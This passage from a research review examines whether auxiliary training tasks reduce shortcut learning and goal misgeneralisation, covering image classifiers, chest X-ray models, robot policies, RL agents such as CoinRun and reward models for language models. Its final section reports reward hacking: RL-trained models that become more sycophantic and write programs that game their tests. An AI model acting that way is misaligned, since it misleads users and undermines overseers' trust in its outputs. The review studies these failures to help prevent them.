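On Multi-MNIST, accuracy rose to 91.5%, higher than with either ordinary multitask training or single-task training. Across this and four other datasets, the average improvement over ordinary multitask training was 5.5%, or 3.0% without the last penalty. PCGrad, which reduces conflicts between the tasks' gradients but does not target shortcuts, gained 3.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to shortcuts.

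The method also needs a second environment for its last penalty, one in which the labels correlate differently. Hu and colleagues used the validation set for this, and added it to the other methods' training data to keep the comparison fair.

Results on the other four datasets also suggest that correlated labels are often harmless. Single-task training did worse than ordinary multitask training by 12.2% on NYUv2 (indoor scenes), 2.5% on Taskonomy (also indoor scenes) and 2.4% on CityScape (street views), even though the test images came from different types of scene, buildings or cities than the training images. The two methods performed about equally on MovieLens (film ratings). Multitask training did clearly worse only where the researchers had built the data so that the correlation would change.

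### Correcting the prediction instead

The auxiliary label can also be used to remove a shortcut. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) gives the example of detecting hats and scarves, as two separate tasks, in indoor photographs. The season influences whether people wear either, but doesn't otherwise affect the picture. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes the two labels correlate. A network trained on these photographs learns to treat a scarf as evidence of a hat, a shortcut that stops working if the mix of seasons changes.

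Makino and colleagues leave training alone and change how the network chooses its answer. Normally each head picks its own most probable label. In their method, the network picks the pair of labels y and y′ with the highest value of

log p(y|x) + log p(y′|x) − α·log p(y, y′)

where p(y, y′) is how often the pair occurs in the training labels. With α = 0 this is ordinary prediction. With α = 1 the network answers as if every pair of labels were equally common.

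Suppose 45% of people in the training photographs wear a hat and a scarf, 45% wear neither, 5% wear only a hat and 5% wear only a scarf. A new photograph clearly shows a scarf but cuts off the top of the person's head. The network gives a 0.9 probability that the person is wearing a hat, purely because of the scarf. With α = 1, we divide by the frequency of each pair and get 0.9/0.45 = 2 for a hat and scarf and 0.1/0.05 = 2 for a scarf alone. These are equal, so the scarf no longer affects the answer. With α = 0.5, the odds of a hat are 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

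The researchers tested this on photographs of people, with pairs of tasks such as detecting hats and long sleeves, and on Taskonomy, where the tasks were to name an object and the type of scene. They simulated changes in the label frequencies by giving test images different weights. The more the frequencies changed, the higher the best value of α and the larger the gain in accuracy. In the main results, they used the best α for each simulated change, which designers wouldn't know in advance. A practical alternative is to choose the largest α that reduces accuracy on ordinary validation data by an acceptable amount. Choosing α this way improved accuracy by up to about 20% under the most severe changes, when the main task was to detect long hair and the auxiliary task was to detect hats.

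This test favours the method because reweighting changes how common each pair of labels is but not what the images for each pair look like, as the method assumes. The test also went wrong for one task, detecting long sleeves, where the changes meant to be more severe made prediction easier.

The correction helped even when Makino and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. This supports the view that the shortcut comes from the correlation in the data, and that sharing a representation can only make it worse. The correction does not change the networks' features, so without it a network would still treat scarves as evidence of hats.

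### Joint training with an unbiased task

An additional task that is free of the shortcut may not stop a network from using the shortcut on the main task. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to diagnose heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected the training patients so that the heart failure diagnosis perfectly matched another attribute, such as being over 63. In other experiments, they blurred one group's X-rays slightly more. Among the test patients, heart failure did not correlate with the attribute. The additional task was to diagnose pneumonia, which did not correlate with the attribute either.

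The researchers compared two ways of using the pneumonia labels. In the first, they trained the network on both diagnoses at once. In the second, they trained it on pneumonia, froze it, and then trained only a new last layer on heart failure. The table also includes a network pretrained on two large public collections of chest X-rays and then retrained in full on the skewed heart-failure data. The figures are AUC for heart failure.

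| Attribute that matched the diagnosis | Full retraining, no pneumonia task | Joint training | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Blur, hard to detect | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Blur, moderate | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Blur, easy to detect | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

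Retraining only the last layer beat joint training for five of the eight attributes. The results for patient attributes are highly uncertain because they come from only 111 test patients. For age, for example, the 95% intervals overlapped (0.73–0.92 and 0.64–0.86). Joint training beat full retraining for six of the eight attributes, so the pneumonia task was not harmful in general, but it left the network free to learn the shortcut as well because each diagnosis had its own head.

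Freezing the body largely prevents this, much as a tight capacity limit did in the reconstruction experiment on artificial data, because the last layer can use only what the network learned for pneumonia and in earlier pretraining. But those features can still reveal the attribute. Jabbour and colleagues checked how well the heart-failure score predicted each attribute in the test patients. A network that ignored the attribute should have an AUC of about 0.5. With only the last layer retrained, the AUC was 0.73 for age and 0.84 for sex, so the shortcut was weaker but still substantial. For the moderate and easy blurs, the AUC was 0.47 and 0.54, so these networks had nearly stopped relying on the blur.

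The researchers also made the pneumonia task itself correlate with the blur. A small correlation did little harm. As the correlation approached 1 or −1, the advantage of retraining only the last layer mostly disappeared for the moderate and easy blurs.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Robot policies are closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the robot receives its goal as a written instruction and can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. A generalist robot policy is a network trained on recordings of many tasks to control a robot from camera images and instructions. Researchers often combine recordings from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes.

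Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets. If each laboratory records its own tasks in its own rooms, a policy can often identify the task from the scene, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

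The researchers measure this link with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if task and scene are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks or scenes in common, and that tasks and scenes vary independently within each. The normalised mutual information is then

4 / (4 + D)

where D is the total diversity within the sub-datasets, the sum of the entropies of the tasks and scenes in each, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one task and one scene, D = 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common scenes, every entropy is 2 bits, D = 8, and the value is 1/3. The scene still rules out half of the tasks, however. Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the link entirely. If O measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 4, the normalised mutual information is at most

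1 − D / (D + 4 − O)

If D = 8 and half of the tasks and scenes are shared, then O = 2 and the value is at most 0.2. With complete overlap, the value is zero.

Xing and colleagues found much less visual and textual variety within Open X-Embodiment's sub-datasets than in common image and image-text datasets. The sub-datasets also had little visual overlap with each other, but their instructions were quite similar. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the features that differ most, in this case the scene. This agrees with the earlier kernel analysis, in which larger features were learned faster.

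One simulation experiment trained three policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own camera viewpoints and object positions, and then swapped the viewpoints. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller gaps between them generally reduced shortcut use. But when the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10 and each task had its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate after the swap fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

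They also fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm. In the fine-tuning data, one object and its instruction appeared only from viewpoint A, and another pair only from viewpoint B. With the viewpoints swapped, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6. Human judges gave this score by rating how far the robot followed the viewpoint, with 0 meaning not at all. When the researchers added a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other viewpoint helped less, with a score of 0.15 and a success rate of 55%.

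Adding a task with a third object clearly helped, although its data never included the original tasks from the swapped viewpoints. A policy could still have fitted all the data by following the viewpoint except when the instruction named the third object. Evidently this rule was harder to learn than following the instruction every time.

### Crossing instructions with visual cues

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of swap to compare policies trained on identical data. In training, instruction A always came with visual cue A and instruction B with cue B. In the crossed test, the robot received each instruction with the other's cue. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue.

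They also tested an auxiliary loss called task scrubbing. They trained a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's image features, but reversed its gradient when updating the visual part of the policy, so that the features changed in ways that make the classifier fail. The table gives results in simulation, where the cue was a large difference in camera viewpoint. Each cell shows the percentage without scrubbing and then with it, averaged over three training runs.

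| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, crossed | Success, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA, no pretraining on actions | 17 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Without scrubbing, the shortcut rate ranged from 0% to 100% on the same training data, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task but still succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials. A low success rate can therefore reflect a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal, so it is useful to count attempts at the wrong task separately.

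Gerigk and colleagues traced the shortcut inside the policies by blocking information from images or instructions at individual layers. In early layers, the image pushed the policy's internal state towards the action that matched the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers. The correction was weak or reversed in the policies that used the shortcut most.

Scrubbing did not delete the cue, because after training a new linear probe could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues think the image features kept changing during training, which made them an unreliable guide to the task and made the instruction easier to use. Simply penalising the policy's attention to images worked for two versions of SmolVLA but left shortcut rates of 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5.

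Scrubbing also worked with other cues. In a real-robot test, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both matched the task during training. The SmolVLA version with the older vision-language model followed these cues in every crossed trial without scrubbing and in none with it, though each condition had only one training run. Even with scrubbing, one of three π0.5 runs in the viewpoint test kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

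The researchers chose the weight of the auxiliary loss partly by its results on crossed trials, so designers would need crossed tests to tune the method. If they can set these up, they may also be able to record some crossed demonstrations for training. All the experiments had only two tasks, and scrubbing may be harder with many tasks because the image often contains legitimate information about what to do.

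### What makes an added task harmful

In these studies, the content of an added task mattered less than how its examples combined with those of the main task. Recording a third object from both viewpoints helped, but giving every task its own viewpoint was harmful. Naming a second digit was also harmful, because the digits came in fixed pairs. If the researchers had drawn the digits independently, the second task would have added at most chance correlations.

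Correlated labels can help. Predicting climate, which correlates with land cover, helped a network classify land cover in Africa, presumably because enough of that relation also held there. Designers therefore have to judge whether a correlation will persist. They can start by counting how often each pair of labels, or each task and scene, occurs together. Combinations that never occur show where a network could substitute one for the other, although the counts can cover only recorded attributes.

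If the missing combinations are too expensive to collect, adding an unbiased task with its own head is likely to help little, as in the X-ray experiments. Freezing the body, scrubbing the image features and correcting the prediction all restrict how the main task can use the shortcut. Freezing requires a source task without the shortcut, scrubbing requires crossed tests for tuning, and correction requires a good guess at how the label frequencies will change.

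## Do auxiliary tasks change the goal a reinforcement learning agent pursues?

Auxiliary tasks can change the goal an agent pursues, at least in a simple setting. In the clearest experiment, an agent's reward fitted three goals equally well, and the auxiliary task determined which one the agent pursued. But that task specified the feature the designers cared about. Researchers have mostly judged the more common auxiliary tasks by how fast agents learn and how well they score. It appears that no one has published an experiment that adds one of these common tasks to CoinRun or a similar game and measures goal misgeneralisation.

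### Auxiliary tasks inside an agent

The best-known example is UNREAL, an agent that learns to play games from screen images. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). They started with an ordinary agent, in which a convolutional network processes each image and a recurrent network supplies memory. One output chooses actions, and another estimates the state's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. They then added three tasks that train some or all of the same layers.

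The first is pixel control. The researchers divided the image into a 20 × 20 grid, and an extra head learns which actions would change the pixels in each cell the most. The agent never acts on what this head learns, so the task affects behaviour only through the shared layers. The second is reward prediction, in which a head looks at three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so the researchers took half of the examples from moments just before a reward. The third repeats the value estimate on stored experience. The total loss is

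L = L_RL + λ_VR·L_VR + λ_PC·Σ_c L_c + λ_RP·L_RP

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_VR is the loss on replayed value estimates, L_c is the pixel-control loss for cell c, and L_RP is the reward-prediction loss.

On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game called Labyrinth, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the ordinary agent. It also reached the ordinary agent's best score about ten times faster, and its results depended less on the choice of settings. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that auxiliary tasks make learning more efficient when rewards are sparse.

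None of these measurements shows which goal the agent learned, because the researchers tested it on the same kinds of levels it had trained on. By the same standard, an auxiliary task would count as a success if it made a CoinRun agent learn ten times faster to run to the right. Reward prediction wouldn't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of running right either. If the coin is always next to the wall, the approaching wall predicts the reward as well as the coin does, and extra examples from just before the reward still show the two together.

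In one Labyrinth level, opponents had random colours and textures in each episode, so the agent could not learn the shortcut of recognising them by colour. This protection came from the level's design and would have worked without auxiliary tasks.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a reconstruction loss on three mazes. It sped up early learning, but final scores were lower than the ordinary agent's. They suspect it made the network concentrate on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects were rarely visible. A network could neglect a coin that takes up only a small part of the screen for the same reason.

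### What the theory covers

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) shows how auxiliary predictions shape an agent's features. The representation is a matrix Φ with one row per state and one column per feature. A head with weights w estimates the value of every state as Φw. The matrix P contains the probability of moving between each pair of states under the agent's current policy, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

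They then add a very large number of heads that all predict the value, each with random weights that stay fixed. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the number of heads, the features change according to

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

An eigenvector of P is a pattern across states that one step of the agent's movement only rescales, by a factor λ. The part of the features that lies along this pattern decays as e^(−(1 − γλ)t). With γ = 0.9 and t = 5, about 61% of a pattern with λ = 1 remains, compared with 6% for λ = 0.5. The patterns that last longest tend to vary smoothly between neighbouring states. The representation therefore learns the environment's structure, even if the agent never receives a reward.

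Without reward, however, all the features eventually shrink to zero. Lyle and Rowland prove that a different auxiliary task prevents this. In this task, each head predicts the total of a made-up reward that assigns random numbers to states. In Atari tests, which again measured scores, agents with this task generally did well where rewards were rare, such as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The theory does not predict which goal an agent learns. Its equations contain the environment's transitions, the training reward, the discount factor and the starting features. When the coin is always at the wall, "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" give the same reward in every training state, so the equations predict the same features for both. They also assume a fixed list of states, so they don't describe what a network computes in a new kind of level. Even the result about the representation applies only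 to heads with fixed weights. When the researchers let the weights train in a small grid world, the features followed different patterns.

What an agent represents may still affect which goal it pursues. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes, and further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained seemed to respond slightly to the coin, so whether the coin is represented may vary between agents. If an agent doesn't represent the coin, an auxiliary task that makes it do so would remove one obstacle to pursuing the coin, though the agent might still run to the right instead.

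### Navigation strategies in a water maze

Liu and Borisyuk (2023) looked at behaviour as well as scores in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the original water maze, a mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. In their simulation, the agent moves in a square arena with an invisible platform near the south-east corner. The only landmark is a small poster on the north wall. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the platform within 200 steps.

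An agent can use the poster to locate itself and go straight to the platform, or it can circle the arena at a fixed distance from the walls until it runs into the platform. Circling is slower but needs less knowledge. Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents with each auxiliary task and ten without any. At eight points in training, they ran each agent for 100 episodes and used an image classifier to identify its strategy from its path. The classifier was about 80% accurate across five strategies, and over 90% accurate at separating spatial strategies, such as direct routes, from circling or being stuck.

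| Added task | Examples | Performance | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a category | Which wall the agent faces, which quarter of the arena it is in | Worse early, generally better at the end | Almost no circling, but more agents stuck early |
| Predict a number | Distance to the platform, steps left in the episode | Mostly no clear change | Steadier growth in spatial strategies |
| Earn extra reward | Visiting new parts of the arena | Faster early learning | Almost no agents stuck |

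Agents without auxiliary tasks still relied on circling near the end of training. Category prediction nearly eliminated it, except in agents that only predicted whether turning left or right would face them east sooner. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the tasks gave agents a sense of direction and position early on, which made direct routes easier to learn. The extra gradients may also have interfered with learning to circle.

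They also measured how closely each auxiliary gradient aligned with the main one. This similarity did not predict which tasks would help, and it was close to zero for the category tasks even though they improved the final result. The inner product ⟨g, a⟩ describes the effect of a single training step, so it can miss benefits that appear only after the representation has changed.

This is good evidence that an auxiliary task can change how an agent pursues a goal, but not evidence about the goal itself. Direct routes earn more discounted reward than circling, so the reward already favoured them. Larger networks trained on much larger batches of experience developed similar strategies without auxiliary tasks, which suggests the tasks partly made up for noisy training.

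The platform also never moved, so we can't tell from the study whether an agent looks for the platform or heads for the south-east corner. If someone moved the platform to another corner, a circling agent would probably still find it, but an agent that learned the direct route would presumably go to the old corner. Auxiliary tasks that improved performance in training could therefore make this kind of misgeneralisation worse.

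### Explanations that name a feature

In an experiment from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), the auxiliary task determined the agent's goal. The agent moved around a room with four objects and earned reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could identify it by any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

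The auxiliary task was to produce a short explanation in words. Some explanations described the relevant property of an object before the agent chose it, and others gave the reason a choice was right or wrong. Different agents learned to explain only colour, only shape or only texture. The explanations did not change the reward, and the agents did not need them in the test.

Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. More than 85% of the time, agents trained with explanations chose by the feature they had learned to explain. The training reward was correct and the agents could still pick out an odd object in the test, but they differed in the kind of odd object they pursued. The experiment is therefore very close to a test of goal misgeneralisation in which no training level distinguishes the goals.

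An agent could have earned full reward by explaining shapes while choosing by colour, so the explanation task must have changed which solution training favoured. The pairing of shapes and colours varied across episodes, so the network could not infer shape from colour and had to encode it. This corresponds to increasing the scale of one feature in the earlier two-feature example. The effect may have been so strong because explaining and choosing were nearly the same task, since both required finding what made an object unique.

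A general reconstruction loss did not have this effect. Lampinen and colleagues trained all their agents in the two-dimensional environment with one, including those that preferred colour. In a harder version of the task, where only one feature was relevant in each episode, agents trained with reconstruction alone learned mainly colour and position, while those trained with explanations succeeded over 90% of the time.

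The main limitation is that designers must know which feature they want. Explanations of colour worked as well as explanations of shape, so an explanation that named a proxy would presumably teach the proxy. The test also used only three training runs per condition, program-generated explanations, and features the agent could see at once. It does not show whether explanations would correct an agent that collects useless keys, a case where the proxy is a means to the reward.

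In another experiment, agents could use a wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture. They had to find out by trial which feature earned reward in that episode before making a final choice worth ten times as much. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this. Such an agent could in principle test competing goals, if it still received reward in situations where the goals differ.

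Language can also describe the goal directly. Starace examines this approach in an MSc thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. But an instruction helps only if the agent follows it, and the robot policies that reached for a Coke can instead of a spoon did not follow theirs. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that giving agents explanations as inputs was less effective than training them to predict explanations.

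### Heads trained to disagree

Designers can use a disagreement loss without naming the feature in advance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one for classifiers. Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The paper's method, DivDis, trains a network with at least two heads that all do the main task. Each head has to label these photographs correctly, but a further loss encourages the heads to give different answers on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. One head may then learn to recognise animals and the other backgrounds.

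The loss is

Σ_i L_i + λ₁·Σ_(i≠j) I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂·Σ_i R_i

L_i is head i's error on the labelled data, and R_i discourages a head from giving the same answer for every input. I(f_i; f_j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If each head outputs "cow" half the time, the mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.69 both when they always agree and when they always disagree, because either answer then reveals the other. It is zero when the answers are independent, as they would be for an animal head and a background head if animals and backgrounds varied independently. Minimising mutual information therefore discourages a head from reversing the other's answers.

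Someone then has to choose a head. DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person supplies their correct labels. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at which parts of an image each head uses.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds where the background predicted every label in the labelled data. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Choosing the better of two separate networks gave only 36.0%, which suggests both had learned the background. The method did less well on the usual version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice.

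If every cow in the unlabelled photographs also stood on grass and every camel on sand, a head that classified by animal would always agree with one that classified by background. The loss would then push at least one of them towards some other feature.

### The ACE result on CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to an agent. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI that looks for several different explanations of the same training data. The agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved the first 50 steps of each level.

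ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the correct function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

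| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.70% |

An agent that always moves right gets more than half the coins by accident, so it is the relevant baseline. The ordinarily trained agent beat this baseline by 3.6 percentage points, and the agent trained using ACE with a human choice beat it by 16.2. With 50,000 test levels, these differences are far too large to be explained by which levels happened to be selected, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs. In one example, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

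The title *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* overstates the result, because the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The results do not separate levels where it died or got stuck from those where it ran past the coin. The developers reported the result themselves, and outsiders can't check how the algorithm found the two reward functions because it is proprietary.

ACE also had access to the kind of level on which the researchers tested it. The unlabelled levels showed that the coin and the wall could appear apart, a human chose which one mattered, and further training changed the agent's behaviour. ACE used less information than the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, but considerably more than an auxiliary loss on the original levels would provide. Because ACE changed the agent's goal by giving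 it a new reward, its result is little evidence about whether shaping a shared representation would be enough.

### An experiment that would test standard auxiliary losses

CoinRun would be a good place for a direct test, because researchers already know how ordinary agents behave there. They could train agents on the same levels with different auxiliary tasks:

| Added task | What the comparison would show |
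|---|---|
| None | How often the ordinary agent misgeneralises |
| Reconstruction, pixel control or reward prediction | Whether common auxiliary tasks affect the goal |
| Predicting the coin's position | Whether strengthening the core feature helps |
| Predicting the distance to the right-hand end | Whether strengthening the proxy does harm |
| Predicting random rewards | Whether any extra prediction task has the same effect |

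Researchers should test each auxiliary task with the coin always at the end of the level, and then with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels, such as 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. If the coin is always at the end, no level distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end, so the task could help only by changing the bias of learning. If a few levels do distinguish them, the task might also help the agent learn from those levels, as related language tasks helped BERT learn from rare counterexamples. Researchers could then express the benefit of a task as the number of randomised levels it replaces.

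The main measure should be how often the agent reaches the right-hand end of the level without collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues count this separately from dying or getting stuck, which are failures of capability. Making the coin invisible to the same agents would show how often they collect it by accident.

Experiments should compare agents trained with and without auxiliary tasks at equal training reward, as well as after equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, an auxiliary task that speeds up learning could appear to correct the goal when longer training without it would have done the same. The auxiliary tasks should also run alongside the main task throughout training, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* treats training on tasks in sequence as a separate question.

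Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that predicting the coin's position would help more than reconstructing the screen. However, their agents had to explain what made an object the right choice, whereas a head that predicts the coin's position would only have to locate it. If the agent predicted the position accurately and still ran past the coin, encoding the core feature would not be enough to make the agent pursue the coin.

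## Do auxiliary losses reduce shortcuts in language-model training?

Auxiliary losses have helped reward models judge unfamiliar responses more accurately, and methods aimed at particular shortcuts have weakened some of them. Training language models to report their own misbehaviour has made hidden behaviour much easier to find, but the experiments provide no evidence that it made the behaviour rarer.

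### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Developers often train a language model on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly. The reward model is usually a language model too, but with a "reward head" that outputs a single number instead of text. For a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, its loss is

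L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, where r is the score and σ turns the difference between two scores, called the margin, into the probability that people prefer y_c. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88.

A reward model can lower this loss by using any feature that chosen responses tend to share. If raters preferred longer answers because they contained more information, the model can score length instead of information. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) as shortcuts, and *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds formatting and stock phrases. A pair in which raters rejected the longer response is a distinguishing example for length. But if raters reward flattery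 itself, the labels are wrong, and fitting them better won't help.

Optimising a language model against the score amplifies the shortcut. Suppose the score is q + 0.5·ℓ, where q is a response's quality and ℓ is its length, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, normally distributed and independent. If we generate 100 responses and keep the highest-scoring one, its quality will average 2.24 standard deviations above the mean and its length 1.12. We get about 90% of the possible gain in quality, but also a much longer response, although length adds nothing to quality. Reinforcement learning can increase length further, because it makes the model produce long responses more often instead of just selecting them.

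In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this amplification in three settings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows results with an added penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Measure | Before | After PPO | After PPO with drift penalty |
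|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

The sycophancy test measures whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. PPO nearly doubled the failure rate while making the model more helpful, so the reward model had evidently learned something about quality as well as the shortcut. Summaries more than doubled in length, but their overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. The drift penalty reduced both the shortcuts and the gain in helpfulness.

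A reward model that learns from correct labels to prefer long answers has learned a shortcut. If a language model is then trained with that reward model and exploits the preference, it is reward hacking, because the reward it is trained on is wrong. An auxiliary loss on the reward model is meant to correct the reward before the language model learns from it.

### Keeping the text-generation head

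The clearest test of an auxiliary task here dates from 2024. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the head that predicts text and trained it alongside the reward head, on a shared representation. The loss for their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) is

L_total = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

where α sets the weight of the text-generation loss. They tried three versions of L_text. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the text head gives to response y, and let β be a constant:

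- The SFT version, named after supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the chosen response. Its loss is −log σ(β·log π(y_c|x)).
- The DPO version without a reference model raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Its loss is −log σ(β·[log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)]).
- The full DPO version (direct preference optimisation) does the same, but first divides each probability by the one the original model gave.

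None of these losses needs new data. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs, then tested it on new pairs from the same source and on two unfamiliar datasets. The figures below give the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher. The ensemble combines three separately trained reward models.

| Training | Pairs | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
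|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With SFT loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Preference loss only | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With SFT loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The gains were larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and with fewer training pairs. On RewardBench, a broader benchmark, the SFT loss improved the score of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2% to 78.4%. The three versions did about equally well on the larger training set, but SFT was the most reliable on the smaller one. In one configuration, the DPO version without a reference model reduced Gemma's RewardBench score from 64.5% to 61.7%. DPO may be less reliable partly because it trains the text head on the same preference problem as the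 reward head, so the same shortcut could work for both.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to less feature distortion. The reward head starts with random weights, so its early gradients are largely arbitrary, but they still change the pretrained body of the model. Continuing to train the model to generate text limits this distortion. Freezing the body preserves the pretrained features completely, but training only a new head gave 66.4% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, the lowest of all the methods they tried with 400,000 pairs.

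This explanation agrees with earlier results on text classifiers, where an auxiliary task seemed to help BERT only when it matched BERT's pretraining task. But the SFT loss also trains the body to model chosen responses, which could help for a different reason. Testing a text-generation loss on unrelated text would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also motivate the method theoretically. They start from a reward model trained against an adversarial language model that seeks high scores, and derive a loss that contains the SFT and DPO terms. In the derivation, the reward determines the language model exactly, but in practice the text head has its own weights, so the theory doesn't guarantee anything about the method. The reward head could still score responses by length while the text head writes fluent ones, and both losses would be low.

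### Results under optimisation pressure

Yang and colleagues next tested whether GRM's scores stayed reliable when responses were optimised to raise them. They used a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality and trained new reward models on 20,000 pairs it had labelled. They then generated up to 405 responses to each prompt, selected the one that a new reward model scored highest, and scored that response with the gold model.

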